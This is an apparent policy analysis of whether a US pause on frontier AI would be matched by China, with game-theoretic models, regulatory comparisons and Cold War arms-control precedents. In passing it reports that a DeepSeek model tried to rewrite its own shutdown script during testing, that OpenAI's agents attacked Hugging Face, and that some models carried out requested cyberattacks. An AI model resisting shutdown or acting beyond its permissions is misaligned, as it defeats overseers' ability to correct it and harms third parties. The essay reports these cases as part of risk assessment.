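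Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resemble the ones companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

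DeepSeek went further on December 3, 2026, when it published a summary of its risk policy. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company sorts unreleased models into three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

- Level 1 models are weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can release them after ordinary safety tests.
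- Level 2 models match the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. An ethics committee has to approve the release of their weights.
- Level 3 models match the best closed ones. DeepSeek will release their weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

These tiers depend on how a model compares with its competitors, not on a fixed level of danger. If the United States stopped and DeepSeek took the lead, its best models would fall into the strictest tier. That is somewhat reassuring, but the committee consists of the company's own staff, who invite outside experts only when they see a need. The tiers also govern release, and a misaligned model could do harm before then.

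### What outside testers found

About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script during testing. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the rate as 12% with DeepSeek's filters running and 40% without them. People who download the weights do not get the filters. The result is worrying, but it is not a comparison with American models.

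Government testers have looked mainly at misuse. When UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to attempt cyberattacks, its safeguards did not stop it. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards for the same tests to measure their full ability, so the results do not directly compare safeguards. In a separate assessment that did compare them, CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did, although it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models.

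Weak misuse filters suggest that a company will accept little inconvenience for the sake of safety, though they don't prove that it would be careless about alignment. Some Chinese companies may be getting more careful. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter report a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September and new curbs on Kimi's help with hacking in October.

### Binding rules

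China relies less on its companies' goodwill because it regulates them more. Developers must label AI-generated content and report incidents, two rules that experts commended in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Since April 2026, companies have also had to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. DeepSeek's committee seems to be one of these. China's highest court has also issued an opinion on damages. Under it, someone harmed by AI software must show that the provider was at fault, but developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*).

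Much of this has little to do with misaligned AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that some official safety standards also serve the Communist Party's control of information. A company could comply with censorship rules and still lose control of its model.

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously to some extent. The country's 2025 emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, and an official safety framework mentions AI that copies itself without permission. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. If that view prevails in Beijing, regulators may not act until the danger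 is close.

The United States relies more on voluntary measures, such as the White House accord. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American agency is clearly responsible for model testing or release decisions. But a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Washington can also act abruptly, as it did in June, when the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute.

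If the United States stopped for good, China's rules would matter more than its companies' voluntary efforts. Beijing could probably halt a Chinese project faster than Washington could halt an American one, but Beijing would first have to believe the project was dangerous.

### Open weights

Chinese companies let anyone download most of their best models, which is the clearest difference in practice. Users who run a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, completed the British and American testers' simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If a Chinese company released dangerous AI in the same way, one careless person who downloaded it could endanger people around the world.

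Beijing has so far accepted the release of open-weight models such as K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see these releases as an unacceptable risk. They may introduce stricter rules for more capable models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

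Open release may also suit a follower better than a leader. A trailing company can win users by giving its models away, whereas a leader has more to lose. Some Chinese laboratories have already begun to keep their best models private. Some American companies also support open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* discusses a letter supporting them that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta have signed and Anthropic did not.

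### The American record

The case for keeping the United States ahead assumes that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. The events of 2026 make that harder to believe. OpenAI led the index's risk assessment category in July, the same month its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, which has the best overall grade, has also had incidents, though less severe ones.

American companies may look worse partly because they disclose more and have more capable agents. Nobody knows how many similar incidents Chinese companies have had. Both American companies also slowed down later in the year. Liu reports that OpenAI said in November it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic delayed its next model. But the attack shows that a company can test for danger comparatively well and still lose control of its agents.

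On balance, the best American companies are probably more careful than the best Chinese ones, though not by a large margin. Gan's assumption that China learns about safety at half the American rate is a reasonable guess, but none of this evidence measures that rate.

### Whether a Chinese leader would have more time

Supporters of a pause reply that an open-ended U.S. stop would end the close race. A Chinese developer in the lead might then face less competitive pressure than any developer does now, and could be careful.

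That would take years. At the pace in Gan's example, a year after drawing level China would lead by only about two and a half months. A Chinese developer that paused for that long to fix a problem could lose the lead if American companies restarted at their old pace. After three years, the lead would be about seven months, similar to the American lead today. China would have more time to spare than this only if it trusted the United States not to restart. But a credible threat to restart would be the United States' protection against a runaway Chinese lead, so it cannot easily keep that threat and also assure China that it won't restart.

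Chinese companies would still be racing each other. Because most of them publish their models' weights, none can expect to stay far ahead of the rest. China would have time to spare only if its government made the companies slow down together, which is also true of the United States.

China might develop AI more slowly if it felt less pressure from the U.S. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. If he is right, a U.S. slowdown would give them one less reason to start pursuing it. But he was describing policy while China trails the U.S., which could change if China caught up, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do want to build superintelligence.

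### When the builder matters

If nobody knows how to align a very capable system, it may hardly matter who builds one. Suppose a Chinese developer faced 50% more danger than an American one, on the scale Gan uses to add up risks. If the American risk of catastrophe were 5%, the Chinese risk would be about 7%. An American risk of 50% would correspond to a Chinese risk of 65%, and 95% to 99%.

How careful the builder is therefore matters most when alignment is difficult but achievable. People who think alignment is far from solved have little reason to care which country builds dangerous AI first, but strong reason to want it built later. Those who put the risk at around 50% have to weigh the time gained against a large increase in danger from a less careful builder.

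### Does dropping safeguards make a country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, argues that the opposite policy, removing safeguards to stay ahead, fails even as a national security strategy. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks its promises of a durable lead, faster innovation and greater security are all false. He also thinks that when each country drops its safeguards to beat the other, both end up more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI they cannot control.

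He argues that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures overstate his case, because a small gap in scores can correspond to a lead of many months. But a lead of several months is still not worth permanently weaker safeguards.

He argues that rules need not slow innovation, citing a pilot of a US government risk framework in which 67% of participants said the framework had streamlined their work. The framework is voluntary, so the pilot is weak evidence about binding rules and no evidence about a halt. His point about security is stronger. An American model without good safeguards can help a terrorist or a foreign hacker no matter which country leads in AI.

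Abiri makes a good case for regulating American companies whatever China does, but not for stopping them. A rule that requires testing might delay a model by weeks, while an open-ended pause gives up the lead entirely. People blur this difference when they call ordinary safety rules "unilateral disarmament."

### Would researchers and companies leave?

A U.S. halt might also push AI development abroad, possibly to places with weaker rules, but there is little direct evidence on this. Abiri argues that investment flows toward regulated markets, citing an 80% rise in European AI investment and a study in which financial technology companies raised 15% more money after joining a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under supervision. But European investment rose during a worldwide boom, and companies join a sandbox because it makes business easier. Neither example is strong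 evidence of what companies would do if their government banned their main line of research.

Data centers would be hard to move, and the United States could refuse to license exports of the chips a relocated company would need. But companies could still rent computing power abroad, and Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London. A pause would therefore have to cover American companies' foreign offices and rented data centers, and it would work much better if Britain and other allies adopted it too.

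Researchers can move abroad more easily than data centers can. ByteDance and Tencent have already hired senior researchers from American companies, and a ban on frontier work would give others a reason to follow. Few would probably leave during a short pause if they were offered well-paid safety jobs, but many more could leave during an open-ended one. The U.S. government could restrict whom they work for, as it did in 2022 when it barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a license. It would have less power over the many foreign researchers in American laboratories.

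Even a modest number of researchers moving to China would help it catch up noticeably sooner. In Gan's simple example, if these recruits made China's own research 50% faster, the time China needed to catch up would fall from 12 months to a little under 10.

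## Whether China would slow down in return

The Chinese government could respond to a unilateral American pause by racing on, perhaps harder than before, by easing off, or by offering to negotiate. Most estimates of a pause don't account for this range of responses. They assume that Chinese developers would carry on as before, only with less American work to copy.

In Gan's simple example, China would take 12 months to catch up. That time would fall to about eight months if Beijing saw the pause as an opportunity and doubled the pace of China's own research, and rise to more than sixteen if China halved that pace. If China agreed to stop too, the pause could last as long as both countries kept to it.

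### Why a rival might race on

*Agreements Have a Clock* gives each country a score for every combination of choices. It multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the value of what the country would then have, then subtracts the country's costs. It assigns invented values of 1 to survival and another 4 to full control of advanced AI. Countries that make the same choice share control equally, and a country that races alone gets all of it.

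| Choices | Risk of catastrophe | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 each |
| One races, the other pauses | 20% | 3.2 for the one that races, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and score 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get if neither raced. With these payoffs, an American pause would give China its best outcome.

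The result changes if Chinese leaders put the risk of racing alone above 34%, rather than at 20%. China would then score less by exploiting an American pause than the 2.5 it would get by joining it, though it would still race if it expected the United States to. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to stop if it is confident that the other will. The United States could give China that confidence by stopping first.

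China's response would also depend on why it is competing. In what political scientists call a "security dilemma," one country's efforts to protect itself frighten another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. If China is competing because it fears American AI, American restraint might ease that fear. If China mainly wants economic growth, or its companies mainly want to beat each other, an American pause would do little to slow Chinese AI development.

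In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to start reducing such fears. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A country announces a concession in advance and carries it out on schedule, inviting a response without demanding one. The rival must be able to verify the concession, and it must be small enough not to endanger the country if the rival takes advantage of it. The country keeps making concessions for a while even if the rival doesn't respond. It makes larger ones if the rival reciprocates, and responds firmly but proportionately if the rival exploits them.

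An open-ended pause breaks Osgood's rule about size, because it risks the whole American lead on one move. A pause of a few weeks with a fixed end date fits his method better. Even a three-month pause would be a fairly large step by his standards, since it would close about 40% of the gap in Gan's simple example.

### Three Cold War precedents

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. Both countries went ahead with their planned tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September. By then, President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then all three countries stopped.

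This moratorium lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. It ended during the Berlin crisis, when the Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. Within about two months it had exploded more than 50 devices, including the largest bomb ever tested. The Soviets had clearly prepared for these tests while the talks continued. The United States resumed underground tests in two weeks but did not start a new series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

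A second attempt went better. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear testing in the atmosphere. In August the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except underground ones. Admirers of Osgood often cite the treaty as a success for his method, although negotiators had been working for five years and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened both sides.

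President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons on November 25, 1969, is the most discouraging precedent. He asked for nothing in return, and the United States destroyed its stocks. His decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its own program. The program came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

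Ken Alibek, once a deputy head of the Soviet program, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. The U.S. restraint was real, but it did not reassure the people whose trust mattered most. The United States lost little, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. It would lose much more by giving up its lead in AI.

The third case shows how quickly a rival can reciprocate. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later, Soviet President Gorbachev announced similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. These pledges took thousands of warheads out of service, while the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. But the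 pledges included no means of verification, and American officials later accused Russia of breaking some of its promises.

In 1991 the American and Soviet governments both had an urgent reason to act, because the Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup and neither wanted to lose track of the warheads scattered across it. Gorbachev might not have responded so quickly if only the Americans had been worried.

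Verifying an AI pause would be easier than finding a hidden biological weapons program and harder than detecting large nuclear explosions. Satellite images can show a big data center but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. China could probably confirm an American pause more easily than the United States could confirm a Chinese one, because American employees and journalists would likely expose cheating.

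### What China says about pacing

Chinese officials have treated American calls to slow AI development largely as an attempt to hold China back. When Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a worldwide slowdown in September 2026, he also called for continued limits on chip sales to China. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, as Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

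The state-run newspaper Global Times published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which cites Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. It also published a more conciliatory article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in which an expert warns that even the winner of the AI race could not escape AI's risks and that cooperation is the only way forward.

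Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He said Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Around the same time, Beijing released an update to its own AI risk framework.

Some of China's leading scientists also oppose a slowdown. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao wants regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back.

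Chinese officials have also shown signs of concern. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports a more favorable official view of direct talks.

These statements are better evidence of how China views the American proposals so far than of how it would respond if the United States actually stopped. Chinese officials were rejecting a plan that would let the United States keep both its lead and its chip controls. Nobody in the American government has offered to stop first. Chinese officials and state media also have reasons to sound firmer in public than their government might be in a negotiation.

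Beijing also had no American offer to accept. On the day Guo criticized the debate, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

### The autumn 2026 talks

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. According to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions of the deal, which are nearly identical in wording.

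On November 10, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after Bessent's speech, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

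The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

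Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports Bessent's view that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

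Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods would still make a pause easier to negotiate, because officials would already have a way to discuss dangerous models. The talks also show that China will agree to small steps when both countries take them together, but they provide little evidence about whether it would reciprocate if the United States acted alone.

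### Whether stopping first gives away bargaining power

If the United States has already stopped developing AI, it can no longer offer to stop in return for China doing the same. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to be prepared to threaten restrictions on the AI-related trade that China depends on ("throttling") to win a deal that binds both countries.

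The threat has some force because Chinese developers still need American chips. But the United States already restricts most of that trade, and the November rules left it with less to threaten. China is ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may legally buy, although Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. The more chips China can make, the less it has to fear from throttling. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need.

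The case for stopping first is that it would make an American offer more believable. Many people in China see calls for a slowdown as a trick to preserve the American lead. A country that gives up part of its lead is harder to accuse of such a trick, and its warnings about the danger sound more sincere. Karnofsky and Lifland both value a pause partly as such a signal. But the signal could fail, as Nixon's did with the Soviet weapons scientists.

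The United States would keep some bargaining power as long as it could credibly threaten to restart. That power would fade quickly, since most of the gap with China would close in the first six months. After a year, China would have little to fear from an American restart except a close race, so its negotiators could gain by stalling.

A short pause with a fixed end date would reduce that temptation. The United States could stop for two or three months and promise to extend the pause only if China joined and accepted inspections. It could add Salib and Goldstein's threat by warning that, if China refused, it would tighten chip controls as well as end the pause. This plan would offer China more than a demand backed only by threats would, and the United States would still be ahead if it failed.

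### What a mutual pause adds

If China joined a U.S. pause, the main benefit would be that the pause could continue past month 12, by which time China would have overtaken a United States that had stopped alone. If the pause lasted only 12 months, China's participation would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 29% to 27% in Gan's main case.

| Pause with safety research | Risk of catastrophe |
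| --- | --- |
| United States only, 12 months | 29% |
| Mutual, 12 months | 27% |
| Mutual, 24 months | 7% |
| Mutual, 36 months | 2.3% |
| Mutual, 48 months | 1.5% |

These figures assume that both countries keep their promises and that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes the takeoff period. If Chinese AI stays dangerous until China finishes too, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk. The takeoff period may also last longer than in Gan's main case. If it would take 36 months at full speed, the same pause leaves a 26% risk even if the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes.

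An agreement could partly solve this problem by requiring China to do as much safety research as the United States. In the main case, that would reduce the risk from 7% to about 4%. It would help much more in the slower takeoff, cutting the risk after a 36-month mutual pause from 10.3% to 1.5%.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Each country would be tempted to cheat. With Gan's scores, a country that secretly resumed development would get 3.2 if it succeeded. If its rival caught it in time and restarted, both would be racing again and score 1.0 each. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%.

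Under that standard, a cheater would still succeed about two times in three. With something so dangerous, a cautious government would probably insist on far better odds.

Monitors also have to catch the cheating before it succeeds, and they have less time to do so the longer the pause lasts, because companies keep adding chips. A secret Chinese project that began on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the level at which the Americans had stopped. If it began a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7.

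Catching a faster project in time takes more monitoring, which costs more. In the example, an agreement is worth 1.5 points more to each country than a race, and each pays 27 points for monitoring intense enough to expose cheating at an average rate of once a month. The most they will pay for is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.056 detections a month. The shortest catch-up time at which this much monitoring still deters cheating is

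*ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / 0.056 = 6.9 months*

The numerator measures how tempting it is to cheat. Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, China's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months and monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth. The visible gap between the countries' models will not have changed by then.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
| --- | --- |
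| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The United States needs two months to restart after catching China | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| China has to match American safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of China's initial progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The United States gets 60% of the control instead of half | 2.9 |

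The dates come from invented values, so they don't forecast how long a real treaty would last. The last row supports Salib and Goldstein's view that China needs a fair share. If a deal gives China less, China has less to lose by breaking it. The agreement lasts until month 25.7 if the American share is 45%.

If limits on compute kept both countries from adding chips during the pause, a secret project would be no faster in the second year than in the first. But governments would have to monitor chip production as well as training, and companies would have less reason to invest.

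Gan also tests the game with the much higher risks from his main case, in which a full-speed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A government that believed this would rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after catching its rival cheating. So its threat to restart is not credible, and monitoring cannot deter cheating without that threat. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months of pause, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the race carries a 28% risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from the deal that they almost immediately stop being willing to pay for monitoring.

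A unilateral pause is a weaker bargaining move if American leaders believe that racing would be disastrous. The more convinced they are, the less China has to fear from their threat to resume.

### The 2029 deal in Plan A

The AI Futures Project describes a much longer agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. They keep developing AI until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, and then pause until 2040. Each country declares its compute, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centers. Companies may train models only in audited clusters of chips and must make their research transparent.

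Five years is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but Plan A's inspectors would already be in place when the pause began, so monitoring might be cheaper and faster than he assumes. However, the pause would start with much stronger AI, which a cheater could use to speed up its research. Shared research might also bring the countries close to level, leaving little or no gap for a cheater to close. When Gan models two equal countries, an agreement can last 12.4 months if cheating gives a country an advantage only after the equivalent of a year of full-speed progress. If six months of progress is enough, the agreement cannot work even at the start. Plan A would therefore need much cheaper monitoring than the example assumes, or strict limits on new chips.

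Another difficulty is that the deal could come after the takeoff period has begun, since the group thinks AI might fully automate coding before 2029. The nuclear test ban, for comparison, took five years to negotiate. An American pause could cover some of the wait, but perhaps only about a year before China caught up.
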